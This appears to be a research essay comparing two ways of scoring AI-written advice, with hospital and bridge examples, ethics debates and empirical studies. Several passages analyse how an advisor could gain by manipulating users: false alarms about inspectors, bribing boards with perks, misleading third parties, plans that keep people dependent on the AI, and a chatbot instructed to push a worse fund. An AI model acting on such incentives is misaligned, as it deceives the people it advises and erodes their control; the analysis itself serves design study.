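This is a worst case, and it requires an irreversible mistake. If an action affects only its own immediate reward, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, the best recommendation does not depend on θ. The losses in their simulations were moderate. In a machine-maintenance problem, ignoring adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the baseline was to never repair, and up to 4.01% with a more careful baseline. In a stylised drug-dosing problem, the largest loss ranged from almost nothing to 6.52%, depending on the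 baseline. A designer therefore needs to know both how often people depart from the advice and what they do instead.

An advisor that correctly accounts for the chance that its advice is followed can never do worse than the baseline, because it can always recommend what people already do. If it knows only a range for θ, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. A hospital advisor that knew only that θ was between 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore recommend the washbasins, which prevent at least 35 infections, over the ventilation plan, which might prevent only 10.

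### When to withhold advice

In that model, recommending what someone would do anyway has the same effect as saying nothing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, drop this assumption and give the machine a "defer" option, which leaves the person alone. If the machine recommends an action, the person takes it with a probability that depends on the situation and the action. Otherwise the person chooses among the remaining actions in the same proportions as they would without advice. The machine should defer when a board is defiant and becomes less likely to install washbasins if told to.

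Chen and colleagues also consider the case where people find advice annoying, and subtract a penalty β each time the machine gives it. They point out that advice is unnecessary for an expert who already performs almost perfectly and for someone who performs badly but is unlikely to listen. At θ = 0.5, the washbasin memo raises the expected number of prevented infections from 20 to 35. The advisor should send it if the board's trouble in dealing with it counts as much as 5 infections, but not if it counts as much as 16.

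For longer sequences of decisions, they prove that the best policy under the penalty gives advice only when doing so, and then continuing with the best unpenalised policy, is worth at least β more than giving no advice from then on. One can therefore find the moments when advice matters most by raising β.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, put acceptance and annoyance into one formula for yes-or-no decisions such as diagnoses. An expert first reaches a decision h, and the AI may then recommend a different decision, ŷ. If V(y, d) is the loss from deciding d when the truth is y, the expected team loss is

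p(accept) · V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p(accept)) · V(y, h) + α

where α is the cost of making the expert reconsider. If the AI stays silent, the loss is V(y, h). The AI doesn't know y, so it averages over the possibilities and speaks only if that lowers the expected loss.

If every wrong decision adds a loss of 1 and the AI's contrary advice has a probability q of being right, the rule reduces to advising when p(accept) · (2q − 1) is greater than α. With q = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the AI should advise an expert who accepts such advice 30% of the time, because 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18, but not one who accepts it 10% of the time, because 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06.

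Wolczynski and colleagues compared a selective advisor built on this rule with one trained only for its own accuracy, which gave advice on every case. They used data on heart disease, loans and staff departures, with simulated experts. In one heart-disease setting, the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time and the accuracy-trained AI 78%, and the AI's advice made the final decisions worse even when reconsidering carried no penalty. The selective advisor either improved the doctor's decisions or made them no worse. The simulated experts accepted advice according to a function that the researchers had chosen from earlier work, so the result shows what an advisor can gain if it predicts acceptance fairly well, but not whether it could predict a real doctor's acceptance that well.

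### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether to count people's likely failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) presents the dispute through Holly Smith's 1978 case. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but she wouldn't write it if she agreed to.

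Actualists judge an option by what the person would go on to do, so they conclude that Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists judge it by the best the person could go on to do, so they conclude that she should agree, because agreeing is the first step of the best course open to her. S_rec resembles the actualist view and S_exec the possibilist one, although the philosophers ask what Procrastinate should do and the scores are for someone advising her.

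The actualists' best argument is that possibilism can require an act that leads to disaster. In a harsher version of the case, the student gets no offers and commits suicide, yet possibilists must still say that Procrastinate ought to agree. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), traces the mistake to a confusion about control. Procrastinate will be able to choose whether to write the review when the time comes, but today she can only choose whether to agree to write it.

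Possibilists reply that actualism lets people escape their duties by having bad characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, though he is able to kill nobody. Under actualism, he should kill one now. A similar problem is quite likely with an advisor that counts the chance that its advice is followed. It would recommend only easy projects to a board with a record of abandoning difficult ones, and nobody would tell the board how much better it could do.

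Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, accept part of both answers. According to a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. Their reason, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), is that evaluating options is separate from choosing which options to compare. Declining is better than agreeing, given what would follow each, but agreeing and then writing is the best complete course of action. An advisor's designer must likewise choose whether the advisor compares whole plans or only the next step.

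The two sides disagree less about advice. Many possibilists accept that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an advisor must also do the best it can, which sometimes means giving false advice. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what he is told, we should not tell him to turn right. Doug Portmore, the possibilist whom Chappell was answering, likewise holds that what we ought to advise someone to do can differ from what they ought to do.

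This is a considerable concession to S_rec, since it comes from people who reject the actualist view of what Procrastinate ought to do. But it also means the best message may be false. For this reason, Chappell does not rely on advice and instead asks what a well-meaning spectator would want Procrastinate to do. An advisor that followed Feldman would badly serve a hospital board that reads a memo as an honest account of the board's best plan.

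An advisor can often avoid saying something false by stating a condition. Possibilists already distinguish Procrastinate's unconditional duty to agree and write from her conditional duty to decline if she is not going to write. Both sides could accept "Agree if you will write the review, and otherwise decline" as true. This advice may still fail, because people who procrastinate tend to be optimistic about what they will get done next week.

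Portmore and Chappell also argued about which failures to treat as fixed. In Portmore's example, Tony will beat his son later unless he lets off steam now by slapping Valerie. Portmore objected that actualism lets Tony justify the slap by his own decision not to reform. Chappell replied that if Tony can resolve now to behave better, doing so is one of his present options and is better than the slap. On this view, someone's later behaviour counts as fixed only if nothing they can do now would change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes securitism, a family of intermediate theories that rest on a similar condition.

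That condition is useful for advisors. Suppose the first step of the ventilation plan included signing a contract that made the board 95% likely to finish once it started. If the board still started only half the time, the plan would prevent an expected 0.5 · (0.95 · 100 − 0.05 · 100) + 0.5 · 20 = 55 infections, compared with 35 for the washbasins and 10 for the ventilation plan without the contract. An advisor that ranks plans by S_exec has no reason to include the contract, because S_exec is calculated as if the board will finish. If the contract cost anything, the plan would rank higher by S_exec without it.

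Possibilism also ignores what a person will actually do. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight. He could play video games tonight and still give tomorrow, so possibilism permits him to play.

### Holding the adoption estimate fixed

A designer might want an advisor to allow for refusals and unfinished work without rewarding it for persuasive memos. One compromise is to estimate adoption from past behaviour and hold that estimate fixed whatever the memo says. If â(p) is the share of similar plans that the board has carried out in the past, the score becomes

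V0 + â(p) · (V(p) − V0).

The formula does not include the memo's wording, w. With estimates of 0.3 for the ventilation works and 0.9 for the washbasins, the plans score 44 and 56 however the memo is worded, so a false alarm about inspectors does not raise a plan's score. Explaining a plan clearly does not raise its score either, so the designer needs a separate standard for the memo.

The three papers' models come close to this compromise to different degrees.

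| Model | What acceptance depends on | Rewards convincing presentation? | Rewards popular actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, main model | One fixed number | No | No |
| Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, extended model | The situation and the action | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The situation and the action | No | Yes |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | The AI's stated confidence and the expert's own | Yes | Only where the expert is unsure |

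Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat adherence as an input that the advisor does not control. Wolczynski and colleagues also estimate acceptance from recorded behaviour, but their estimate rises with the AI's reported confidence. They want the advisor to learn to give advice that is "inherently convincing". In one simulation, a doctor was 97.5% confident about every patient but right about only 60% of women. The advisor learned to give this doctor more accurate and more confident advice than its rivals gave.

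The design limits how much the AI can exaggerate, because its stated confidence is the share of training cases in which the rule behind the advice gave the right answer. But a rule that covers only a few patients can have a high success rate by luck, and a search for convincing rules could favour it.

Even if the score ignores wording, an advisor that plans several steps ahead can gain by making people more compliant. Chen and colleagues prove that higher adherence never lowers the best achievable result, and in their model adherence can differ between situations. If boards follow advice more readily when they have no engineers to check it, a plan that cuts the engineers gets credit for the resulting compliance. Updating the estimate â creates a similar incentive. A memo that wins the board's trust today raises tomorrow's â, so an advisor rewarded for tomorrow's scores has a reason to write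 persuasively. The designer can remove this second incentive by scoring each recommendation with the estimate made beforehand and giving no credit for later changes in it.

Popularity is harder to remove because it is a property of the plan itself. Suppose the advisor adds a new boardroom to the ventilation works. The extra cost reduces the infections prevented from 100 to 95, but past boards adopted projects with such perks half the time. The score rises from 44 to 20 + 0.5 · 75 = 57.5, which is higher than the score for the washbasins. The advisor has in effect bribed the board, even though nothing in the memo is misleading.

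Using the same estimate for every plan would also remove the reward for popularity. With a common value of 0.6 and no chance of stopping halfway, the ventilation works score 68 and the washbasins 44, the same order as under S_exec. If the board's real adoption probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.9, the hospital prevents 44 infections on average when it could have prevented 56. A common estimate applied to each step separately still favours plans that are useful when half-finished. At 0.6 per step, the two-step ventilation plan scores 20, no better than sending nothing, and the washbasins score about 39. This version keeps the best argument for S_rec and does not reward charm or perks, but it will sometimes recommend plans that the board was never going to adopt.

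Past behaviour is also an incomplete guide to whether people will follow advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that when the advice matches what people would do anyway, nobody can tell whether they followed it. An advisor that mostly recommends familiar plans therefore learns little about how people would respond to unfamiliar ones, and a low estimate of the chance that they would follow an unfamiliar plan can persist because nobody tests it.

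Chen and colleagues' learning method avoids this by assuming full adherence at first and lowering its estimates as people refuse. That works well when a failed recommendation does little harm. But a hospital that stripped out its ducts and only then learned that its true θ was 0.5 would have suffered a heavy loss, so the cautious estimate is a better starting point for plans like that.

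## How far apart are the two scores when AI advice is tested?

Medical researchers have standard ways of measuring both the effect of prescribing a drug and the effect of taking it. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning the treatment. To estimate it, researchers compare everyone assigned to the drug, including people who never took it, with everyone assigned to the alternative. The per-protocol effect is the effect the trial would have found if everyone had followed their assigned treatment throughout.

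If assigning a drug is like recommending a plan, the intention-to-treat effect is S_rec minus the value of recommending nothing, and the per-protocol effect is S_exec minus the value of leaving the plan undone. According to *Designing target trials using electronic health records*, the two effects are equal for treatments such as a single-dose vaccine given at a controlled site, where everyone follows the protocol (a = 1). They can differ for a drug that people must take every day for three months.

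*Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus statement on bowel disease, recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis in pragmatic trials, partly because it is less likely to overstate how well a treatment works. A patient who plans to take every pill would probably rather know the per-protocol effect.

### A trial with 200 hospitals

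Suppose a health ministry tests the washbasin plan by sending the memo to 100 hospitals chosen at random and nothing to 100 others. Half the hospitals in each group are well run and prevent 30 infections a year with their existing hygiene campaign. The other half are badly run and prevent 10. The washbasins would prevent 40 more at either kind of hospital, but well-run hospitals are more likely to act on the memo.

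| Hospitals that received the memo | Number | Infections prevented at each |
|---|---|---|
| Well run, adopted the plan | 40 | 70 |
| Well run, refused | 10 | 30 |
| Badly run, adopted the plan | 10 | 50 |
| Badly run, refused | 40 | 10 |

The hospitals that received the memo prevented 40 infections on average and the others prevented 20, so the intention-to-treat effect is 20. If every hospital had installed the washbasins, the average would have been 60, so the per-protocol effect is 40.

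Comparing the hospitals that adopted the plan with those that refused it overstates the effect of the washbasins, because 80% of the adopters are well run, compared with 20% of the refusers. The adopters prevent 66 infections on average and the refusers 14, a difference of 52. If washbasins did nothing, the adopters would still prevent 26 infections and the refusers 14, a difference of 12.

The analyst can get the right answer by comparing hospitals that are equally well run. The figures are 70 and 30 among well-run hospitals and 50 and 10 among badly run ones, a difference of 40 in each group. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of adopters also gives 20 / 0.5 = 40. This second method works here because no hospital installs washbasins without the memo, the memo changes outcomes only through the washbasins, and the washbasins have the same effect everywhere.

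Real trials have the same problem. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* gives the example of a new heart drug. Patients who take it faithfully may also be the ones who take their blood-pressure medicine, which could explain their better health. The prescription is assigned at random, but patients decide whether to take the pills, so a per-protocol estimate needs the same adjustments as a study with no random assignment.

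### Patients who took their placebo

From 1966 to 1969, the Coronary Drug Project trial enrolled 8,341 men who had previously had a heart attack, and it gave 2,787 of them a placebo. In the placebo group, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among men who took at least 80% of their pills than among those who took fewer. Since the pills had no active ingredient, the men who took them regularly probably differed from the rest in other ways. The result is a well-known warning about adjusting for adherence. Some researchers concluded that nobody could do so reliably, and that only intention-to-treat results could be trusted.

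Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that this was too pessimistic. They used 39 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial and repeated measurements of most of them at later visits. Their method gives extra weight to men who kept taking their pills although their records suggested they would stop, so that these men stand in for similar men who did stop. After this adjustment, the estimated difference in deaths ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

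The adjustment needed a lot of data and still left the result very uncertain. In the main analysis the difference was 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.2 to 13.2. Most people who study advice don't have records like these, so they would usually do better to decide at random who carries out a plan.

A trial of zinc supplements for people with HIV who drink heavily shows how far the two effects can differ. Its outcome was the change in a health-risk index, where lower is better. *Per-protocol analysis of the ZINC trial for HIV disease among alcohol users* reports an intention-to-treat effect of −4.68 and a per-protocol effect of −8.01, 1.7 times as large. Neither effect was statistically significant, so the ratio is only an illustration.

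The second figure also depends on what counts as following the treatment. It was −4.07 when the analysts required people to take 70% of their pills, −8.01 at 80% and −12.34 at 90%. An execution score is similarly ambiguous until someone states how completely the executor carries out the plan.

### Personal advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured both adoption and outcomes. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (May 2024 version). Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied the model's instructions between groups. A ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed the model's advice and answered questions about their well-being.

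In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants reported following the advice. This estimates a, although people may misremember or give the answer they think researchers want. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The model also made suggestions in the hobby group, where 59.5% reported following them.

People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, and the rate was above 60% even when the stakes were high. This bears on the argument that people's good sense filters out bad plans, because they should be more selective when more is at stake. But the evidence is only correlational, and participants had little reason to refuse advice because a safety system had removed anything potentially harmful before they saw it.

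At the follow-up, people assigned to receive advice were no better off than those assigned to the hobby conversation. The difference in well-being was −0.02 on the study's combined scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Because the assignment was random, this intention-to-treat comparison approximates a difference in S_rec. However, it measures the effect of advice relative to a chat about hobbies, rather than to no conversation.

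Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. Nobody had had time to follow the advice, so the difference came from the conversation itself. Perhaps talking about a personal problem was less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

The study cannot provide an estimate of S_exec. At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who did not, but carrying out the plan may not have caused the difference. The corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17, so the placebo problem applies here too. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

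Suppose the simple formula held and the hobby chat had the same effect as no advice. Then an effect of at most 0.04 with a = 0.756 would mean, roughly, that following the advice improved well-being by at most about 0.05, and both scores would be close to the fallback. These assumptions are doubtful because the hobby group also received advice and often followed it. Still, high adoption makes it harder to attribute the disappointing result to people ignoring the advice.

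### The same advice with different results

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 business assistant, then measured revenues and profits. The comparison again approximates a difference in S_rec, this time between having the assistant and not having it, and it has the advantage of measuring money instead of opinions.

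The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. The assistant caused entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly to do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. An earlier version by Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8%. If the two groups were equally large, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would average to a 2.5% gain, which is hard to detect when business results vary widely.

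The difference seems to have come from which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose to implement. The researchers found no sign that weaker entrepreneurs asked worse questions or got worse answers.

This makes it hard to assign the assistant a single recommendation score. Each entrepreneur picks from its many suggestions, so the same set can have a high S_rec for one person and a negative effect for another. The trial also doesn't show whether the weaker entrepreneurs picked bad suggestions or carried out reasonable ones badly. If they picked bad ones, better advice would include fewer suggestions that are easy to choose by mistake. If they carried out reasonable ones badly, a suggestion's execution score depends on who carries it out. To tell these apart, researchers would have to assign suggestions at random instead of letting people choose.

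### Convincing advice and actual decisions

Some experiments measure what people decide but not whether the decision turns out well. They provide evidence about *a*, and they show that people's impressions of an advisor can be poor predictors of *a*.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made donation decisions with real financial consequences after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons for their recommendations. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

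Hackenburg and colleagues got a very different result in their experiment, where AI systems raised charitable gifts by 21.3 pence. The systems were instructed to persuade, which may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. If that explanation is right, current models can change what people do with their money but don't necessarily do so when they are only giving advice.

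A chatbot's instructions can also lead people to make a worse choice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), a post on an investment blog, describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people about the bank's financial interest made no difference.

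The funds' execution scores are unusually easy to rank because the better fund pays more however the index performs. The chatbot's words don't change either fund, so they affected results only through people's choices. The post is a second-hand account of the experiment. The experiment tested an advisor that was trying to mislead, so its figures don't indicate how often honest advisors cause such errors.

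Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied how AI advice affected household spending. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly divided them into four groups. One received information about past inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes, a third did both, and the last did neither. The assistant generally advised people to spend less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it barely changed their understanding of economics. People can evidently act on advice without learning much about the reasons for it. The spending figures are evidence about whether people adopted the advice, not about whether cutting back was good for their households.

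Most of these studies involve a single conversation, whereas a hospital board might consult the same advisor for years. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model received summaries of earlier conversations or of a questionnaire about the user. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than this personalisation did, but the different kinds of personalisation affected how receptive people were to advice. An adoption probability measured after one conversation may therefore be out of date by the fifth, although the study is better evidence about attitudes than about what people went on to do.

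### Medical decisions with a model's help

Medical questions often have a known correct answer, which makes the two scores easier to compare. If a correct decision is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the execution score of "use the model's answer" is the share of questions the model gets right by itself. The recommendation score is the share that people get right after seeing its answer.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, note that earlier research had typically tested people and systems separately. They used interviews and a randomised trial to study how people decide where to seek care. In the interviews, people described using symptom apps and language models to gather and analyse information, but combining it and making the final decision themselves. We therefore can't assume that people using a model will be as accurate as the model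 is on its own.

Doctors are more likely to spot a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians whose work included skin conditions. Each completed 16 rounds, giving 736 paired decisions. The physicians did not know beforehand that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. The model's help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

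The model was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the experiment, so a physician who copied every answer would score about that on the whole pool, but one who used judgement could do better. Suppose a physician working alone is right on 70 cases out of 100 and the model is right on 86. If the physician accepts all 86 correct answers, rejects the 14 wrong ones and gets half of those cases right, the total is 93. S_rec (93) is then higher than both S_exec (86) and the fallback (70), which the simple formula does not allow. The formula fails because the physician adopts the advice exactly when it is correct, an advantage that false reliance removes.

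Fewer studies directly measure what patients do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that the evidence on chatbots for symptom assessment rests largely on what people intended to do rather than what they did. In the experiments it covers, people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but they may have been wrong about what they would do.

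### Research ideas before and after execution

The cheapest way to test advice is to ask experts to read it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) did this in two studies with 210 participants in total, comparing advice from language models with the highest-voted advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and judged it more effective. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Nobody carried out the advice, so "effective" means that the experts thought it was likely to work.

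A rating of the written proposal may be a forecast of S_exec, but it can also reflect clear writing, ambition or a pleasant tone. It also differs from S_rec, because a reader can admire a plan without adopting it. The only way to find out whether the rating matches S_exec is to carry out the plan.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with research ideas about language models. An earlier study had collected ideas from human experts and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expert reviewers had rated the proposals.

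1. Forty-three researchers chose topics they knew about. The study then assigned each of them an idea at random from those topics, without revealing whether a person or the AI had written it. In total they carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones.
2. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. On average they spent 103 hours on the work.
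3. Fifty-eight expert reviewers read the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews and used nearly the same rating form as in the first study.

Random assignment avoids the problem with the placebo patients, because researchers could not choose the ideas that looked most promising. The ratings after execution therefore approximate S_exec, with experienced researchers as the executors. These ratings are still opinions, but reviewers formed them after seeing the results.

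| Average rating out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterward. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. It is less certain that the human ideas were better. If each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. Some become significant if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not really independent.

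Poor execution does not seem to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell. Reviewers rated both groups similarly on code quality and on how faithfully the projects followed the original ideas. In six AI projects, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. This sometimes removed the part reviewers had found most exciting, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects.

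A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted the method might be completely ineffective. Suppose an idea is worth 8 if it works and 2 if it doesn't, and it has a 30% chance of working. Its execution score is 0.3 · 8 + 0.7 · 2 = 3.8, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and other weaknesses that weren't apparent in the proposals.

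For individual ideas too, the rating on paper usually correlated only weakly with the rating after execution. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting on paper even tended to be rated less exciting after execution. An advisor that ranked its ideas by experts' ratings of the proposals would therefore have had little success finding those that scored highest after execution.

The study covered only 43 projects, all on new ways of prompting language models, and such ideas are quick to test. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the study excluded it. This makes the execution scores slightly too high, since a plan that nobody can carry out has failed. Newer models may also be better at predicting which ideas will work, but the study has no evidence about them.

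### The comparison still missing

These studies give good reason not to substitute approval for either score. But none of them estimates the gap between S_rec and S_exec for the same AI-written plan in realistic conditions.

Measuring that gap would take three randomly assigned groups. The first would receive the plan as a recommendation they could ignore, the second would have to carry it out, and the third would receive nothing. In the hospital trial, these groups would average 40, 60 and 20. Testing a second plan the same way would show whether the two scores rank the plans differently, which matters more to an advisor than the size of the gap. Otis and colleagues have in effect run the first and third groups, and Si and colleagues have run something like the second, but the two studies used different kinds of plans and measures of success.

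Such a trial would be easiest for short, inexpensive tasks whose results are quick to measure. Researchers could pay people to complete an assigned plan, as Si and colleagues did, although payment might make them work harder than people who chose the plan themselves. The trial would also need to use current models, because the outcome trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the execution study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 experiments described here mostly recorded attitudes, decisions or spending, so they don't show whether newer models' advice leads to better results when carried out or whether people are only more willing to follow it.

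## Who is imagined carrying out the plan, and what do they know?

A plan's execution score depends on who the advisor assumes will carry it out. Changing that assumption can also change which plan scores highest.

A village crosses its river by ferry and asks an advisor to propose a bridge. Let U be the hours of travel the villagers save each week compared with using the ferry, so V0 = 0. There are three designs:

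- A timber bridge carries only light vehicles and saves 50 hours. If it fails, the villagers can soon clear it away, and they lose 10 hours.
- A steel arch carries lorries and saves 100 hours. If it fails, the wreck blocks the ferry and the villagers lose 50 hours.
- A light cable bridge crosses at a better spot and saves 120 hours, but it stays steady only if motors adjust the cables many times a second. Failure again costs 50 hours.

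The table gives each executor's chance of success, followed by the execution score.

| Executor | Timber bridge | Steel arch | Cable bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers, with their usual lapses | 80%: 38 | 30%: −5 | 0%: −50 |
| Copies of the villagers who always obey | 90%: 44 | 60%: 40 | 10%: −33 |
| A skilled engineering firm | 100%: 50 | 90%: 85 | 30%: 1 |
| The AI system itself, controlling machines | 100%: 50 | 98%: 97 | 90%: 103 |

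The timber bridge ranks first when the villagers or their obedient copies carry out the plan, the steel arch when the firm does, and the cable bridge when the AI system does. The steel arch's execution score ranges from −5 to 97 depending on the executor, and each score is correct for its executor.

### Real builders and ideal ones

If the villagers are going to build the bridge, using them as the executors gives the most realistic forecast. They skip steps, put off unpleasant jobs and misread drawings, and the score reflects all of this. The designer still has to decide how much they can skip before they are no longer carrying out the plan. The same problem arose in the zinc trial with patients who took only some of their pills.

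Predicting lapses also brings back some of the incentives of S_rec, because the villagers work from the plan's text, which can affect how well they keep working. A plan might score higher because it includes a monthly feast and fewer people drift away, or because it falsely warns that children will drown if anyone skips a bolt. Holding the rate of lapses fixed, like the adoption estimate, would remove this incentive.

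To predict lapses, the advisor also needs a detailed model of the villagers' minds, which is what it would need to manipulate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute touched on this in his answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He wanted designers to understand the relative risks of a system that carries out its own plans and one that reasons about its user's thoughts to find plans the user can carry out.

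With the engineering firm as the executor, the score depends more on the design and less on the village. The advisor needs to know how steel behaves and can largely ignore village morale. But if the village can't hire such a firm, the score of 85 is for an option it doesn't have, and villagers who build the arch themselves should expect −5.

The gap can be even larger when the AI system is the executor. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Karnofsky applied his tool idea to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to maximise its reward. A program would compute the best policy for AIXI, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. People would then carry it out with other tools. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's plans are "naked motor outputs", signals to whatever machinery the agent controls, with no description in human terms. For the bridge, such a plan might be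 a list of currents to send to the cable motors each millisecond. It scores 103 because AIXI is in a position to send those currents, but the villagers couldn't even start to carry out the plan.

Even a readable plan can depend on the AI staying in charge. Armstrong expects plans to score higher if the AI oversees them, which would favour plans that keep people coming back to the AI for instructions.

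### The obedient copy

One of the commenters on Yudkowsky's post suggested a way to keep the user's abilities in the score and leave out the user's reluctance. Yudkowsky had argued that a system scored on the user's happiness would be under pressure to convince the user to take drugs. The commenter had understood Karnofsky's proposal differently:

1. The system builds a model of the world, including the user.
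2. It removes the user from the model and puts in a similar user who always does what the system recommends.
3. It searches for instructions that lead this obedient copy to achieve the goal inside the model.
4. It reports the copy's actions to the real user.

The commenter wrote that if the goal were happiness, the system would simply instruct the user to take drugs, because in the model an instruction is enough. The instruction is still harmful, but the system gains nothing by disguising it.

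In the village example, the imagined copies tighten every bolt because the plan tells them to, so the warning about drowning children no longer improves compliance, and neither do flattery or false deadlines. The probability of adoption in the model is 1 regardless of the wording, so there is no reward for tricking the user into complying.

The proposal assumes that a designer can make a person more obedient without changing anything else about them. But independence leads real people to catch errors as well as to lapse, and an obedient copy would do neither. For example, a villager who stopped to question instructions might notice that a drawing calls for an 80-metre beam where 8 metres would do, whereas an obedient copy would order the 80-metre beam.

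The designer also has to say what obeying means when an instruction is beyond the copy's abilities. If the copy is told to "weld this joint perfectly" and does so, it is no longer a copy of a villager. The sensible rule is that the copy tries and does as well as the villager would. This leaves a little room for deception, because people can't control some useful states of mind. A worker high above the river may be steadier if told that the scaffolding is safe, whether or not anyone has checked it, but ordering the worker to feel calm wouldn't have the same effect. The lie could raise the plan's score. It might not appear in the report, which lists only the copy's actions, and the real worker, who wasn't told it, would then do worse than the copy.

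The largest difficulty is deciding how many people to imagine as obedient. If only the mayor who asked for advice is obedient, the plan still has to win over everyone else. The highest-scoring plan might then tell the mayor to mislead the farmer who owns the riverbank, so the scoring would reward deceiving other people instead of the user. If the farmer is obedient too, the plan can tell the farmer to give up the land for nothing, and the score depends on a gift that the real farmer would refuse. A reasonable compromise is to imagine only the people who have agreed to build the bridge as obedient, leave everyone else as they are, and rule out plans that deceive them.

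A designer can also use the copy to find out how much a plan depends on discipline. Obedience adds 45 points to the steel arch's score and only 6 to the timber bridge's, which the village would probably want to know before choosing.

### What the executors know

Equally skilled executors can get different results if they know different things. Suppose the engineering firm builds the steel arch, and the plan says to place the southern footing four metres from an oak tree. A flood then washes away part of the bank, leaving the oak at the water's edge. The crew will place the footing elsewhere if they know its purpose, but they may pour the concrete into the river if they know only the instruction.

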